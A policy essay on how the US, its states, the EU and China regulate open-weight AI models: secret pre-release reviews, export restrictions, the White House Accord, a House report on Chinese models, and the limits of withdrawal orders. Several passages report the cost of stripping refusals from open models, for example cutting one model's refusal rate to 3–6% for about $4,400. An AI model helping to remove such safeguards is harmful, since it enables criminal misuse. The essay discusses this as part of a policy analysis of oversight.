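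The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the framework is secret. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the details outsiders could not establish. A non-profit sued for the documents. By late November, the government had claimed that all 60 pages it found were exempt from disclosure, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash,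 Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The measure was compulsory and applied only to Anthropic, which took both models offline for everybody.

The government then let the models return in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline for a few more days. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government had requested this limit but had not ordered it.

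Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that calling something a request means little once the government has shown how it can punish a company. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, notes that OpenAI had to wait until 8 July for approval to launch its model broadly. OpenAI also cited the model's new abilities as a reason for a gradual release, so fear of punishment may not fully explain the wait. But the company said publicly that it did not want this kind of approval to become normal, which suggests that it would have moved faster without government involvement.

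Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, also criticised the restrictions, saying that almost nobody in the field believed the action against Fable had a factual basis. Representative Lori Trahan objected that appointees were choosing who could use a model "company by company", with no law behind their decisions. These are serious problems with improvised enforcement, even for people who think the government needs some power to suspend a dangerous model.

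### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The promises are voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

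The Accord now has deadlines. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Meta and Nvidia both publish open-weight models, so the Accord could affect how they release some of them. An auditor could check, for instance, whether Meta had run its own tests before publishing weights, but not what people did with the weights afterwards. The Chinese companies behind the strongest open models did not sign the Accord.

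### The House report on Chinese models

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The report compares these models with the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone companies bought despite official warnings, and that Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. The committees' chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into other products.

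The committees examined three companies:

- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.
- DoorDash counted 25 families of Chinese models in more than trivial use. It could replace most of them almost at once, but one that it had built into a larger system might take up to six months.
- Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the original.

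Bot Mutiny found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed. The committees could question these companies because each is a known business, but they could not have sent questions to an unknown person running the same models privately.

The report also notes that someone reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. That is many times the $200 another team spent removing refusals from an older, smaller model, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

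The report makes 12 recommendations, none of them binding yet. They include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the report also recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

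A ban in federal contracts would apply to models that companies have already downloaded, which almost nothing else in American policy does. The government could not delete the files, but it could make a contractor choose between the model and the contract. The ban would depend on contractors knowing what their products contain, which is the purpose of the bill of materials, and it would not affect anyone who doesn't want a federal contract.

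### Making companies disclose what they use

The administration is considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the plan, but as of 20 November it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. The aim is to make companies rely less on Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing.

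The disclosure would be compulsory, but the pressure to stop using the models would come from customers and the press. Like the posted rulings of the diamond dealers' club, disclosure would work on those with a reputation to protect. Airbnb has already told Reuters that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones through approved American providers.

A disclosure rule would also have to define a Chinese model clearly. Thomson Reuters said it had "substantially retrained" the version of Qwen it uses. The rule would have to specify how much retraining makes a model American, and patchy records of where models come from would make that hard to check.

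The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with no exemption for open weights. When developers release such a model, they must publish a report on its abilities, intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

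A developer can meet these duties and still publish weights that it describes as dangerous in its own report, provided it has been honest and followed its framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Open-weight developers have to learn of incidents from others, because they lack the usage records in which the operator of a hosted model may notice them.

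New York's RAISE Act covers much the same large companies from January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither state law provides a way to retrieve published weights.

Congress could override both. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in June that would create a federal system and temporarily block certain state AI laws.

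### The European Union's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties but not the other two. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people use, alter and redistribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

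The licence matters because many developers call a model open while restricting what people may do with it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said a developer loses the exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires separate permission for users above a certain size. Llama's licence would not qualify because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

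A model can keep the exemption even if its licence bans dangerous uses. The guidelines allow restrictions meant for safety if they are proportionate, are based on objective criteria and do not discriminate between people or groups. A behavioural-use licence with a few narrow bans could therefore qualify, while a vague clause like Llama 2's ban on operating "heavy machinery" would be harder to defend. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's courts could interpret it differently.

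Models that pose a systemic risk get no exemption, however open their licence. Their developers must test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text.

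Llama 3.1 405B used all 405 billion parameters for each of about 15.6 trillion training tokens, so its training took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, had a trillion parameters but used only about 32 billion for each token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold, although it outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most tests. On these figures, both models are below California's threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but it must decide case by case.

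Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers apply to the developer, but other people can alter a published model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes a copy modified this way escapes these duties. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the copy to commit a crime.

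### China's rules cover services

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer it to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Under technical guidance from 2024, providers were to build only on foundation models that the authorities had registered. The rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, and posting weights for foreigners to download does not in itself count as offering the model to that public.

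A downloaded model therefore comes under China's AI rules once somebody uses it to run a public chatbot in China. As in other countries, the AI rules do not cover someone using a private copy, although China's general laws on crime and online content still apply.

China's official policy favours open release. The State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees. The committees see this as a strategy to make other countries dependent. A safety framework published in September 2025 under the guidance of China's internet regulator warns that open release can spread a model's flaws to models derived from it and help criminals build malicious versions, but it creates no licensing requirement.

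The House report also mentions accounts that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which fits Uren's report of possible export limits on weights. Such limits might be intended to serve commercial or strategic aims rather than safety, though they would also keep the weights from foreign criminals. Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at the start of November.

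### Should governments review open models too?

MacCarthy wants the American review to cover open and closed models equally. By MacCarthy's account, the exemption for open models came after Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies campaigned against proposed restrictions on Chinese models. MacCarthy agrees with the companies that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks they went too far in also getting open models exempted from testing.

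A review of an open model can measure what the model could do after somebody has removed its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Critics object that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip out its safeguards, but the ease of removing them is a reason to do this kind of review. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that closed models can also lose their safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. His reply is only partly convincing, because distillation copies a model's abilities into another model and leaves the original's filters in place, and a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the fine-tuning.

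A more practical objection is that some developers would not take part. The framework is voluntary, and in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". If only American developers submitted their models, only their releases would be delayed. A review that held up the best American open-weight model by the full 30 days would have widened its lag behind the best Chinese one from 84 days to 114.

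Some kinds of review, however, do not require a Chinese developer's agreement. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 without controlling its release, because Moonshot first offered it as a hosted service. MacCarthy proposes that the United States make compliance with its safety rules a condition of entering the American market for all models, open or closed, American or foreign. That would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate if it wanted paying American customers, but a weaker reason if it only wanted people to download its files.

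The government would need legal authority to require a review. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to legislate, and names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. The Center says any power to restrict a model, including an open-weight one, should come with disclosure requirements and access to the courts.

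No American law could stop a release in China, so MacCarthy also proposes that the two governments agree on norms for dangerous models. The agreement would be narrow and technical, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control but not disputes over chips. The two countries already work together against child abuse networks and some online fraud, and their officials were due to begin talks on AI safety in September.

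Both governments regard the people in those examples as criminals, whereas Beijing encourages open release. The two governments would be more likely to agree on a few extreme abilities than on open models in general. Violations would be easier to detect than under most arms control agreements, since a government could hardly hide that it had let a company publish forbidden weights. The difficult part would be agreeing beforehand on which test results should stop a release, and trusting the other side's tests of models that outsiders have not seen.

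### What a withdrawal order can achieve

Because Anthropic hosted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government could change its decision about who should have access to them, and each change took effect.

Suppose the Commerce Department had tried the same with Kimi K3 a week after its weights came out. It could have told Hugging Face to remove the files and American cloud companies to stop running them. Companies like DoorDash would have complied, though replacing a model built into their systems might have taken months. People with copies on their own machines would have been unaffected, and anyone abroad could have kept sharing the files. The order would also have been hard to refine, because no one could have restored the model to defenders while keeping it from attackers who already had it.

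The Commission would face the same problem if it told a developer to recall an open-weight model. A kill switch required by American law would work only on models that somebody hosts. A government that wants to keep an open-weight model out of circulation has to act before the developer publishes it, but the American framework for reviewing models before release does not cover open ones.
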